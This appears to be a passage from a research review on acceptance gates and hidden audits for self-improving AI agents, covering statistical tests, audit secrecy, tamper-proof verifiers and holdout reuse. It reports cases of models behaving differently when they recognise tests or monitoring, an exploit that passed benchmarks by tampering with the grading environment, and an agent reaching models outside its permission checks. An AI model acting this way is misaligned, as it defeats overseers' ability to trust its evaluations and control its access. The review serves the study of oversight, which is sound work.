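The agents found about equally good programs in all three conditions, but the unprotected ones then overwrote theirs, so extra search doesn't explain these results. Adding back the average loss from each run's peak gives peaks of 14.6 without protection, 14.4 with the self-test gate and 15.8 with SEAL.

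Keeping the old state therefore explains most of the gain in this experiment, but something still has to trigger the return to it. The self-test gate rejected four candidates per run on average, so the agents' own tests must have caught some bad edits. With MiniMax-M2.7, however, the self-test gate rejected nothing and the model finished at 1.6. SEAL rejected eight of that model's candidates, and the model still reached only 2.5. It would be useful to compare the self-test gate with one that rejects the same number of candidates at random. If the random gate did nearly as well, the benefit would come from making fewer changes rather than from the test results.

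The gap is much larger in the main experiment. Among the five models that finished under the self-test gate, that gate averaged 9.6 and SEAL 21.6. The outside evidence therefore added 12 points in this experiment, compared with 1.5 in the other. The main experiment had three runs per entry, but the numbers of proposals were unequal. The other experiment kept those numbers equal but covered only four models and reported no spread. Together, the results support the claim that an audit adds something to a rollback, but they do not establish how much.

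The gain may also have come from the conditions in the audit games. The final evaluation used conditions that the agent didn't know about, such as sticky actions, so the agent had no reason to write a test for them. If the audit games also used sticky actions, SEAL was selecting programs that cope with them. The audit and the final evaluation used separate game instances, and the paper treats the audit's game dynamics as a separate setting, but its main text doesn't specify those dynamics.

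Two experiments would answer the question. One would run the audit under the ordinary game rules, and the other would tell the agent about the sticky actions and let it write its tests accordingly. Guo and colleagues include neither among their six conditions, although one of the six shows that revealing the audit scores tends to weaken the gate. Knowing the conditions of use is a real advantage for an auditor and a good reason to have an audit. But if most of SEAL's gain came from that knowledge, an agent with the same knowledge might have written much better tests itself.

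### The held-out gate of Regimes

*Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a similar gate for an agent that answers questions about long chat histories. The questions come from LongMemEval-S, a 500-question benchmark. Each run uses 50 questions for development and holds out another 100. A language model looks at the failures on the development questions and writes a repair, typically a few extra lines of instructions for the model that answers. The repair then has to pass four checks.

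1. An automatic inspection looks for forbidden or malformed code.
2. A trial run in an isolated environment must finish without crashing.
3. On the development questions, the repair must reduce the type of failure it targets without lowering overall accuracy.
4. On the held-out questions, accuracy with the repair minus accuracy without it must be at least zero.

Both gates require only that the candidate do no worse on the hidden tasks. Regimes doesn't allow even small losses, and it also requires an improvement on the development questions, whereas SEAL doesn't require improvement anywhere.

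In the first run, a repair raised accuracy on the 50 development questions from 0.70 to 0.88, a gain of nine questions. On the 100 held-out questions, accuracy rose by 0.04, or four questions, which could be noise because repeated runs of the same model differ by roughly 0.02 to 0.04. The gate accepted the whole repair, including instructions about weddings and sale prices that fitted particular development questions, although Nakajima writes that it "kept the overfit portion out". The held-out questions corrected only the estimate of how much the repair helped.

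The held-out questions also removed very few candidates. Over five further runs on fresh splits of the benchmark, the model wrote 44 candidates. The first two checks removed one, the development questions removed 27, and the held-out questions removed two of the remaining 16. The loop accepted the other 14. In the summary, Nakajima credits the held-out gate with rejecting many overfitted repairs, but the development questions accounted for 27 of the 30 rejections. The final gains on held-out questions were 0.10, 0.08, 0.06, 0.05 and 0.01.

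The run that ended with a gain of 0.01 shows how a rule against regressions can fail even when every change satisfies it. The run accepted six changes, five of them instructions for the answering model. Those five changed held-out accuracy by +0.01, +0.07, +0.09, 0.00 and +0.01, each measured against the version just before it. These gains did not add up because later instructions acted on questions that earlier ones had already dealt with. The final version fixed seven of the original errors but introduced six new ones.

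Nakajima suggests raising the threshold to about +0.02 and stopping once the gains level off, and predicts that the run would then have ended after the third change. Nobody has tested this. A threshold of +0.02 would also have blocked the first change, so the run would have gone differently and might have produced a worse result.

### Rules that demand proven improvement

Self-improving systems usually keep any change that scores higher than the current version, without allowing for luck. Suppose a loop tests 99 changes, none of which makes any difference. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen and colleagues calculate that the loop will accept 4.2 of them on average if the errors in the scores are independent and the current version is not re-scored for each comparison. Its reported score will rise by about 2.5 standard deviations of the noise. In their survey, only 17 of 90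 studies of recursive self-improvement used an acceptance rule that allows for noise, and none of 20 established works did. The first figure is rough, because an AI assistant proposed the classifications and people checked this item only in a random sample of 30 studies.

A rule can allow for noise by comparing the two versions task by task. It counts only wins (tasks that the candidate solves and the incumbent doesn't) and losses (the reverse), because tasks that both solve or both fail don't show which version is better. If the candidate is no better, a win is at most as likely as a loss, like heads in a fair coin toss. Five wins and three losses are then unremarkable, since eight tosses give five or more heads 36% of the time. Eight wins and no losses would happen only 0.4% of the time.

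*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) builds a gate on this test. The gate accepts a candidate only if the wins are statistically convincing and the losses stay below a set share of the tasks that the incumbent solves. It can also give each loss more weight than a win. With the same budget, the gate ended with a higher score than the keep-if-higher rule in all 20 combinations of four language models and five benchmarks, by 8.7 points on average.

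Accepted changes also broke a smaller share of solved tasks in 19 of the 20 combinations. For DeepSeek-V4 on a mathematics benchmark, the share fell from 36.5% to zero. The task-by-task comparison produced about 6.2 of the 8.7 points before Wang and colleagues added the statistical test, so much of the benefit may come from noticing broken tasks that are hidden in an average. The paper doesn't report how much the results vary across repeated runs, and its guarantee covers one comparison at a time, not a whole run.

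*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses a test that can stop early. It works like a bet with a starting stake of 1, which is multiplied by 1.5 after each win for the candidate and halved after each loss. The gate accepts the candidate once the stake reaches 20, for which eight wins in a row are enough, and rejects it if the tasks run out first. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the gate checks.

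The experiments used small language models that revised their own prompts. When no real improvement was available, the keep-if-higher rule still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them were false promotions. The smallest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy. PACE accepted less than one change per run. But when a modest improvement of 0.18 was available, PACE gained only 0.14, while the keep-if-higher rule gained the full 0.18 but also accepted some harmful changes.

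Limiting errors over a whole run requires stricter tests than limiting them for each change separately. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the formal proof that the Gödel machine requires with a statistical test, and limits the chance of even one false promotion in an entire run to 5%. To stay within that limit, each test has to be stricter than the last. The first may have a 2.5% chance of a false promotion, and the tenth only about 0.05%.

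They tested this on a small problem, choosing settings for a program that calculates integrals, in 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. A quick comparison on eight sampled tasks led to at least one false promotion in 76.5% of the runs. The strict gate had none, and its final versions solved 77.7% of the tasks, compared with 75.8% for the quick comparison, but it needed 8.9 times as many comparisons. A plain 5% test for each change also had no false promotions and needed slightly fewer comparisons than the strict gate. In a separate calculation with at most 512 observations, a test at the 5% level detects a gain of 0.10 in 29% of cases, but in less than 5% of cases at the stricter level left for the tenth attempt.

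### Choosing between the rules

The rules can lead to different decisions on the same evidence. In the invented example below, the incumbent solves 60 of 100 hidden tasks. SEAL's allowance is again 5%, or three tasks here. The Regimes column covers only its check on held-out questions. The last column uses the coin-toss test at the 5% level.

| Result for the candidate | SEAL | Regimes | Keep if higher | Proven improvement |
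|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 wins, 0 losses | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| 30 wins, 24 losses | accept | accept | accept | reject |
| 5 wins, 3 losses | accept | accept | accept | reject |
| 4 wins, 4 losses | accept | accept | reject | reject |
| 3 wins, 5 losses | accept | reject | reject | reject |
| 1 win, 9 losses | reject | reject | reject | reject |

The second row shows how an average can hide new failures. The candidate solves six more tasks overall, but it fails 24 of the 60 that were solved before.

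Wu and colleagues report a real case in which the rules disagree. They trained an image classifier, accepted one large improvement, and then tested a second candidate on 25,000 randomly drawn images. It had 401 wins and 405 losses, so their gate rejected it, but SEAL would have accepted it with almost any allowance. On a separate set of images, the two versions differed by 0.04 percentage points, so neither decision would have done harm.

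Over many rounds, though, such decisions add up. A change that makes no difference has at least an even chance of passing a rule that only blocks regressions, and a better chance if the rule includes an allowance. Under Sun and colleagues' definition, each such pass is a false promotion. SEAL is designed to stop large losses rather than to prevent false promotions, and the Atari results should be judged by that aim.

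Small losses can also accumulate, because each candidate is compared only with the latest incumbent. With an allowance of 5%, ten rounds of barely acceptable candidates could take the audit score from 14.2 to 8.5 without a rejection. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) call this *bio-creep* in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. In their simulation, each update to a diagnostic program lost a little on one of two measures of accuracy and gained half as much on the other. Under an approval policy that compared each update only with the last approved version, the program ended up significantly worse on both.

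Requiring proof avoids most of this, but it can halt a loop. A change that solves four more tasks out of 40 and breaks none is a gain of ten percentage points. Under PACE, it raises the stake to only 1.5⁴, or about 5, so the gate rejects it. Some useful changes also bring no gain until a later one builds on them. An agent stuck at −21 in Pong may need several edits before it wins its first point, and a gate that requires proof would discard each of them. ZayxShawn therefore advises against a strict gate where real gains are likely to be tiny and missing one does more harm than accepting a bad change.

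None of these studies compares a rule like SEAL's with a requirement for proven improvement on the same proposals, so the choice has to depend on how much harm each of the two errors would do. Requiring proof makes sense when changes are hard to undo or hidden tasks are plentiful. When the agent is still searching and changes are easy to undo, blocking only clear regressions is probably the better rule, provided that something limits the total loss. Feng and colleagues found that bio-creep stayed under control when each update had to be acceptable against every previously approved version, not just the latest. SEAL could similarly audit each candidate against a few older versions as well as the incumbent, but this would require more hidden games per round.

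## What the system must not see, alter or recognise

All the gates described so far assume that the optimiser and the verifier are separate. But the optimiser may learn what the audit contains or change how it runs, and the candidate may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Ordinary software can do a lot to keep an audit secret and protect it from changes. Recognition is harder to prevent, because testing a system requires showing it a task.

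### What the optimiser can learn about the audit

Information about an audit can reach the optimiser through at least five channels.

| What gets through | What goes wrong | What closes the channel |
|---|---|---|
| The test tasks | Changes fit these tasks and nothing else | Run the audit on a separate system |
| Results for each task | The search concentrates on the tasks that count | Keep these results in the auditor's records |
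| The overall audit score | The score becomes a new target | Return only the decision |
| Accept or reject decisions | Each decision gives away a little about the tasks | Limit the number of decisions, or replace the tasks |
| Training data that contains the tasks | The model recalls answers instead of working them out | Use unpublished tasks and screen the training data |

SEAL, the gate that Guo and colleagues built, returns only accept or reject decisions. Ten rounds can produce at most 1,024 different sequences of decisions, so the agent can't learn much from them in a short run, though it can learn more in a long one. Keeping the gate secret doesn't make an audit complete, because the gate may still lack the one task that would expose a fault.

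Separating a model from the answers in software keeps them secret more reliably than telling it not to look. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a coding agent writes graders for tasks. The researchers measure the graders' quality against correct verdicts that the agent must not see. The code that generates the graders never loads the code that scores them, so the verdicts cannot reach the agent.

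Veritas also went through its own improvement loop, whose edits could have included knowledge of particular tasks. An automatic check rejected edits that named a task or benchmark. The loop then kept an edit only if the resulting graders agreed better with the correct verdicts on a separate set of validation tasks. It kept four edits in 32 rounds.

### Revealing the audit scores

Guo and colleagues tested how much it matters to keep the audit scores secret from the agent. In a sixth condition of their Breakout experiment, the gate ran the same audit as SEAL, but after a rejection the agent also received the audit scores. The table shows the mean and spread of the hidden Breakout scores from three runs after ten rounds.

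| Model | Decision only (SEAL) | Scores revealed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 11.4 ± 10.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |

No model did better with the scores revealed, and five of the six did worse. DeepSeek's two entries are identical, including the spread, which would be an odd coincidence if they came from separate runs. If revealing the scores made no difference, the other five models would all do worse only about 3% of the time.

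The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. For at least four of the six models, the means and spreads imply that the best run with revealed scores beat the worst run under SEAL. Doubao accounts for about 60% of the total difference, and its runs under SEAL were the least consistent of all. Without Doubao, revealing the scores lowers the average from 18.8 to 15.9.

It is also unclear why the scores made the results worse. Guo and colleagues think that an agent starts optimising for a score once it can see it, but an agent that gets at most ten reports in a run has little to overfit to. The scores may instead have led it to make small adjustments to a rejected program when it should have tried something else. If overfitting was the cause, the audit scores should have risen while scores on the hidden evaluation fell, but the main text of the paper doesn't report this comparison.

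The audit was much better than none, even with its scores revealed. The average across the six models was 9.1 without the audit, 15.4 with revealed scores and 21.5 with secret ones, so in this experiment the outside comparison helped about as much as the secrecy did. The results don't support the objection that secrecy deprives agents of the feedback they need to repair their mistakes, perhaps because the agents still had their own tests for debugging.

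### Tasks that leak into training data

An auditor can keep every score secret and still fail if the tasks were public before the loop began. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, was long the standard test for coding agents. In February 2026 the AI company OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gives as one reason that models which had seen the problems in training were more likely to solve them, because they had extra information that helped them pass tests for requirements missing from the task descriptions. Higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark rather than programming skill.

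According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could all reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. The article gives 59.4% as the share of flawed tasks in the benchmark, but that figure applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which models often failed.

Memorised tasks affect a gate differently from a public ranking. If the candidate and the incumbent run on the same underlying model, both have the same memorised fixes, so neither gains an advantage. But those tasks can no longer detect a regression, because a change that ruins the agent's ability to locate a bug may go unnoticed when the model has memorised the fix. If the loop also retrains the model, the candidate may have been trained on tasks that the incumbent wasn't, and can then win without being any better.

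The safest remedy is to write new tasks and never publish them. Even then, each audit shows the tasks to the model, so an auditor who uses a commercial model needs an assurance that the provider won't keep the transcripts for training.

### A gate that the system cannot change

Computer security has a standard for checks that a program must not be able to avoid, the *reference monitor*, which James P. Anderson described in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. A reference monitor is the part of a computer system that decides whether a program may use a file or a device. The system has to invoke it for every access, no program may be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to check thoroughly. All three requirements also make sense for an audit of a self-improving AI.

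Invoking the gate every time means that no change takes effect without going through it. Stored memory is easy to overlook. If the gate checks every change to the code, but the agent can also write notes that all later versions read, the agent can modify itself through those notes without an audit.

An auditor has to protect both the grader and the evidence it uses from tampering. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified and two other benchmarks without solving any task, because the graders relied on an environment that the agent could change. An auditor can avoid this by testing the agent's finished work in a clean environment that the agent never had access to.

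A verifier should also be careful about relying on the agent's own account of its work. Veritas writes graders under rules that give the final state of the environment priority over the agent's messages. If an agent reports that it cancelled a booking, the grader checks whether the booking is still in the database.

Few graders are small enough to check thoroughly. As Zhang and colleagues recount, 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and discarded 68.3% of them. The remaining tasks were the source of SWE-bench Verified, but a year later, 26 of its 500 tasks still had tests that accepted wrong fixes. SEAL's audit is easier to inspect because it only runs a game and averages the points. A language model used as a judge can't be checked thoroughly, because nobody can work out from its parameters everything it would accept.

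### RSIGym's isolation and its three audits

Meng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *RSIGym*, built a similar research environment. A research agent tries to improve a target system made up of a language model and its harness. The agent works in a small container that holds its harness code, its data and its notes. It has to call one of five outside services to train a model, run it, get help from a stronger model, evaluate a candidate or use an extra computer.

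Another service checks every call against the run's permissions and remaining budget. An experimenter can therefore let the agent change only the training data, only the harness, or both, without rebuilding anything. The platform holds the passwords for the outside providers. The services also keep their own records of what they executed, so the researchers don't have to rely on the agent's report. At the end, the platform evaluates the submitted system once, using settings fixed in advance.

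Three audits follow each run.

1. An overlap check compares the training data with the evaluation tasks and looks for shared sequences of 13 words or word fragments. A check like this finds copies but may miss paraphrases.
2. A provenance check traces where the submitted model came from.
3. A language model reads the record of the run and the submitted files, looking for breaches of the rules.

The isolation was good but incomplete. In one run, the agent used models through a route the permission checks didn't cover, until a separate monitoring agent reported it and Meng and colleagues stopped the run.

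### An honest run can still be a regression

Every submission in the study passed all three audits, including some that made no improvement. In one run, Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, tried to improve a smaller model's results on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Claude could change only the training data and had no access to the public internet.

The agent collected about 2,600 recorded attempts at tasks and trained nine versions of the model. Its early training data mixed the model's reasoning into its answers, so those versions learned not to reason, and the five that the agent evaluated scored only 0.034 to 0.056. After finding the mistake, the agent trained a version on 690 of the original model's attempts, with the reasoning kept separate. This version scored 0.101 in development, and the agent submitted it. In the official evaluation it scored 0.0787, below the starting system's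 0.1049. The run took eleven and a half hours and cost $469.

The development score of 0.101 means the system solved nine of 89 tasks, with one attempt at each. The official evaluation allowed three attempts per task, and the submitted system succeeded in 21 of 267 attempts, compared with 28 for the starting system. If the attempts were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten, so the regression isn't certain. But there is no sign of improvement, and SEAL's rule with a 5% allowance would have kept the starting system.

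A second run came closer to self-improvement in the strict sense, because the model Qwen3.8-27B was both the research agent and the model to be improved. Further training raised its score from 0.58 to 0.75 on the six tasks it used to compare candidates. But six tasks were too few for choosing between candidates, and on all 37 tasks of the official evaluation the trained system scored 0.5626, slightly below the original's 0.5666.

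Most runs did better than these two. In the main experiment, in which agents could change both the model and the harness, 29 of 30 runs improved the target system. Meng and colleagues point out that the agents had worked on the same tasks during development, so none of these scores comes from held-out tasks. The three audits establish whether a run kept to the rules. Deciding whether to accept its result is a separate step that requires comparing it with the incumbent on tasks the agent hasn't seen.

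### Recognising a test

Hiding tasks stops a candidate from preparing for them, but the candidate still has to read them during the test. A language model may then notice invented data, tool results that don't fit together, or an obstacle that looks planted. *Evaluation awareness* is a system's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that it has already influenced the results of behavioural tests of models.

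If the incumbent and the candidate both score ten points higher in the test than they would in ordinary use, the comparison is still correct. It goes wrong when one of them reacts to the test more than the other, perhaps because its underlying model is newer. Even without any intent to deceive, a loop could also accumulate changes that improve behaviour only during tests, because the gate can't distinguish them from real improvements.

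Reports on models released in 2026 mostly show increasing awareness of being tested. Anthropic found hints of this awareness in Claude Opus 4.8, along with a tendency to reason about grading, and judged the effects on behaviour to be modest. It reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to an OpenAI document quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

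*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the most detailed figures, which concern Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's investigators reviewed transcripts of behaviour tests using tools that read a model's internal states. A judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

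As cheema objects, these figures don't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. To correct a score, an auditor would need to know both.

Counting how often a model mentions a test is not enough to show how often it recognises one. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than its predecessor, but Anthropic found that it could often tell tests from real use without saying so (quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between what a model represents internally, what it says and what changes its behaviour. The paper concludes from measurements of six open-weight models that no single metric captures all three.

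### How recognition changes behaviour

One way to measure the effect is to give a model the same task with and without a hint that it is a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with a task that offered a forbidden shortcut. When the instructions stated that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the share of attempts in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

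Hints about monitoring can have a similar effect. In *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, Fadelli describes an experiment in which ten models chose between following a rule and acting on a value such as sympathy. They followed the rule more often when told that someone might monitor their answers, by about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model. The rules were worded differently from one value to the next, so it is hard to say how much of the variation between values is real.

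Both experiments suggest that models behave better when they expect someone to check, so they would behave better in a test than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the opposite in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a safety test and in comparable situations from real use, and all six did worse in the test.

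Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a comparison between a test and real cases from anonymised records of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The test measured whether an agent respects warnings it comes across during its work. Success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test than in the real cases. Depending on the model, agents mentioned a test in their reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

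The purpose the models attributed to the test seems to have mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly identified it as a test of whether they respect warnings, but in only 22.8% when they mistook it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions, presumably because a model that expects an attack treats the warning as part of it. To check the cause, Hsu and Arnesen changed the instructions. Telling the agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference, while naming the right or the wrong purpose shifted the success rate substantially in opposite directions.

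This may also explain peralice's result, because a benchmark of "agent behaviour" gives clues about the test's purpose as well as its existence. At a gate, a candidate may wrongly pass because it guessed what the auditor wanted, or wrongly fail because it guessed incorrectly. Hsu and Arnesen's evidence is also limited, since they studied only six models and could match test cases to real cases only approximately.

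### Making a test resemble ordinary use

A hidden test can become less reliable even if nothing about it leaks. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) warns that a test that seems realistic to one generation of models can look artificial to the next. In a self-improvement loop, the candidates may get better at recognising tests while the audit stays the same. OpenAI still finds fixed tests useful for comparing models, so this is a reason to renew the tasks rather than abandon them.

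Tests built from real work are harder to recognise. In *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, OpenAI researchers estimated how often a new model would misbehave by testing it in simulated everyday use. The model showed signs of recognising a test about as often in the simulation as in real use, which was not true of traditional tests. For types of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed by at least half, the simulation gave a better estimate than the previous rate in 8 of 11 cases, and a better estimate than a set of difficult prompts in all four cases. But Infobae notes that even when a simulation is based on real conversations, inconsistent answers from simulated tools can reveal that it is artificial.

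An auditor can also measure how much recognising the test affects a particular decision. They would run some tasks twice on both the incumbent and the candidate, once as usual and once with a statement of what the test measures. If the statement changes the candidate's results much more than the incumbent's, part of the candidate's apparent gain may exist only under test. This wouldn't catch a candidate that had already recognised the test without the statement. Comparing its test results with records of real use would, but those records don't exist until someone has accepted the candidate.

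## False improvements from reusing one hidden test set

Useless changes can pass a gate even when its tasks stay secret and no candidate detects that it is being tested. Hidden tasks are expensive to make, so auditors usually reuse them every round, and each round is another chance for a useless change to pass by luck.

### A loop in which nothing helps

The earlier figure of 4.2 useless acceptances from 99 proposals comes from a null model by Chen and colleagues. In this model, every proposal is exactly as good as the starting system, and the loop accepts any proposal that beats the best score so far.

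1. Only luck separates the scores, so each of the first i scores is equally likely to be the highest. The i-th score therefore sets a new record with probability 1/i.
2. The starting system's score is the first, so the expected number of acceptances is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 = 4.2.
3. The reported score at the end is the highest of 100 draws. If the errors follow a bell curve, it lies 2.51 standard deviations above the truth on average.
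4. An audit on tasks that played no part in the loop finds an average gain of zero.

For systems that solve 60% of their tasks, one standard deviation is 4.9 percentage points on a test of 100 tasks and 1.1 on a test of 2,000. The imaginary gain would be about 12 points on the small test and 2.7 on the large one.

The score curve of such a loop looks natural because it rises quickly at first and then slows, as it would if the system had already made its easy improvements. About half of the 4.2 acceptances fall within the first ten proposals, and even 1,000 proposals produce only 6.5.

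The model is a reference point, not a forecast. It assumes independent errors, but successive versions of a system tend to fail the same tasks, so their scores rise and fall together. With perfectly correlated errors, the loop would accept nothing. The model also leaves out systematic grader bias, which can distort the results of even a fresh audit.

### Selection, repetition and adaptation

Sun and colleagues trace false promotions to three causes. *Selection* happens within a round. If a gate scores eight equally good candidates and picks the one with the highest score, that score overstates the candidate's quality by about 1.4 standard deviations on average. *Repetition* lets small error rates add up over many tests, as in the earlier example of a gate that accepts 5% of bad candidates. *Adaptation* happens when later proposals build on earlier results from the same tasks.

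Using fresh tasks in every round would remove adaptation but not selection or repetition. Statisticians have long corrected for those two by counting the tests and making each one stricter. That correction assumes that the test set did not influence the candidates. In a loop, that assumption fails after the first acceptance, because the incumbent now contains a change that happened to suit these tasks.

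In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show how much reusing a holdout set can inflate measured accuracy. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random numbers as attributes and a label chosen by coin toss, so no method can really predict more than half of the labels. Half of the examples formed the training set and half the holdout set. A simulated analyst then used a seemingly careful method to analyse them.

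1. The analyst picked attributes that correlated with the label in the training set, and kept only those that also correlated with it in the holdout set, in the same direction.
2. From these, the analyst took the 500 with the strongest training correlations.
3. Each of the 500 attributes got one vote on the label of an example, and the majority decided.

This classifier scored over 63% on both the training and holdout sets, but only about 50% on new data. About 500 of the 10,000 attributes pass the first step by chance. Each tends slightly to agree with the holdout labels, and together they raise the holdout score by 13 points. Only one classifier was used in the final test, so correcting for the number of classifiers would have made no difference.

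A self-improving agent could do the same through a long series of harmless edits that each pass the gate because they happen to suit a few hidden tasks.

### Earlier remedies

Dwork and colleagues' main remedy is Thresholdout, a program that controls the analyst's access to the holdout set. In a self-improvement loop, the optimiser would have to go through it to use the hidden test set.

1. The optimiser submits a version, and the program computes its score on the development tasks and on the hidden tasks.
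2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, the program returns the development score. The optimiser learns only that this score was about right.
3. If they differ by more, the program returns the hidden score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget is gone, the program stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold. The noise makes the answers *differentially private*, which means that replacing any one hidden task would barely change the probability of any answer, so the optimiser can't learn much about individual tasks. In the coin-toss experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting with a threshold of 4 points. When the researchers made 20 of the attributes informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

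The mathematical guarantee requires far more hidden examples than the experiment used. With the constants in Dwork and colleagues' theorem, answering 200 questions to within 5 points at 95% confidence would take about 6 million hidden examples, even with a budget of one correction. They say these constants are not meant for direct use, and their experiment used weaker settings.

A second program in the same paper, SparseValidate, only answers yes or no and limits the number of yeses. Its guarantee comes from the small number of answer sequences this limit allows. A hundred yes-or-no answers can form about 10³⁰ sequences, but only 166,751 contain three yeses or fewer. Suppose a test would give a wrong yes on fresh data one time in a billion. Even if the analyst adapts to all hundred answers, the chance of a wrong yes on the next question is at most 166,751 in a billion, or about 0.02%. Gates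 that return only a decision rely on the same principle, since they reveal little if they rarely accept anything.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) addresses competitions such as those on Kaggle, where hundreds of teams repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Its mechanism gives a team a new score only if a submission beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and it rounds that score to the nearest multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a margin of one point and a best score of 60, a submission that scores 60.6 gets 60, and one that scores 61.4 gets 61.

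A team's score can rise only a limited number of steps between 0 and 100, so the number of possible answer sequences stays small. In the worst case, an ordinary leaderboard's error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, while the Ladder's grows with the cube root of the logarithm of that number. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions therefore multiplies the ordinary leaderboard's error by ten and the Ladder's by about 1.26. In a simulated attack, Kaggle's scoring method quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder showed only a small bias.

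The Ladder's absolute guarantee is still loose. For 200 submissions and 10,000 test examples, the theorem allows an error of about 15 points at 95% confidence, which is too large for a gate that has to detect a gain of one point.

The version with one Ladder for each team also depends on nobody opening extra accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Parallel runs of a self-improving agent would probably have the same effect if they share what they learn, because 20 such runs using one hidden set are like one participant with 20 accounts.

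### How REUSE divides its error budget

REUSE, a method from Sun and colleagues, limits the chance of any false promotion in a whole run, usually to 5%, even though the gate uses the same hidden tasks throughout.

1. Before the run, the auditor draws the hidden tasks at random from the kind of work the system will do.
2. In each round the optimiser proposes up to K candidates, based on development data and the gate's earlier decisions.
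3. The gate runs each candidate and the incumbent on the hidden tasks and applies the coin-toss test described earlier to the candidate's wins and losses.
4. A candidate passes if the probability of so many wins by luck is no more than half of its share of the error budget. The other half pays for a lower estimate of how much the candidate gained.
5. If several candidates pass, the gate promotes the one with the largest average gain.
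6. The optimiser learns only the decision.

Guo and colleagues' experiment with revealed scores suggested that secrecy helps, and this proof requires it. Once the optimiser's random choices, development data and starting system are fixed, the hidden tasks can influence a proposal only through the decisions, so any given sequence of decisions leads to the same next candidates whatever the hidden tasks contain. In principle, someone could therefore draw up a tree of all possible runs before choosing the tasks, and every comparison in it would be an ordinary, valid test. The real run follows one path through the tree, so if the error probabilities across the whole tree add up to at most 5%, the chance of a false promotion in the real run is also at most 5%.

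For round t, after p promotions, the share of each comparison is

δ = α / [t(t+1) × (p+1)(p+2) × C(t−1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹],

where α is the total budget and C(t−1, p) is the number of ways to place p promotions in the earlier rounds.

With a total budget of 0.05 and eight candidates a round, each comparison in round 1 gets 0.05 / (2 × 2 × 1 × 8), or about 0.0016. If there were two promotions before round 10, they could have happened in any of 36 pairs of earlier rounds, with 64 choices of winners for each pair. That makes 2,304 possible histories, each with eight new candidates to test, so each comparison in round 10 gets 0.05 / (110 × 12 × 36 × 512), or about 2 in a billion.

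A candidate with no losses needs 11 wins to pass in round 1 and 30 in that tenth round. Sun and colleagues also approximate the smallest gain the gate can reliably detect as √(2d × ln(2/δ) / n), where n is the number of hidden tasks and d is the share of tasks on which the candidate and incumbent get different results. The table uses d = 10%.

| Round | Earlier promotions | Share per comparison | Smallest detectable gain, 2,000 tasks | Smallest detectable gain, 10,000 tasks |
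|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0016 | 2.7 points | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 0 | 0.00003 | 3.3 points | 1.5 points |
| 10 | 2 | 2 in a billion | 4.5 points | 2.0 points |
| 200 | 0 | 8 in 100 million | 4.1 points | 1.8 points |
| 200 | 6 | about 10⁻²⁵ | 7.6 points | 3.4 points |

Promotions use up the budget much faster than rounds do. Two promotions by round 10 leave a smaller share of the budget than 199 rounds with no promotions. The detectable gain grows more slowly because it depends on the square root of a logarithm.

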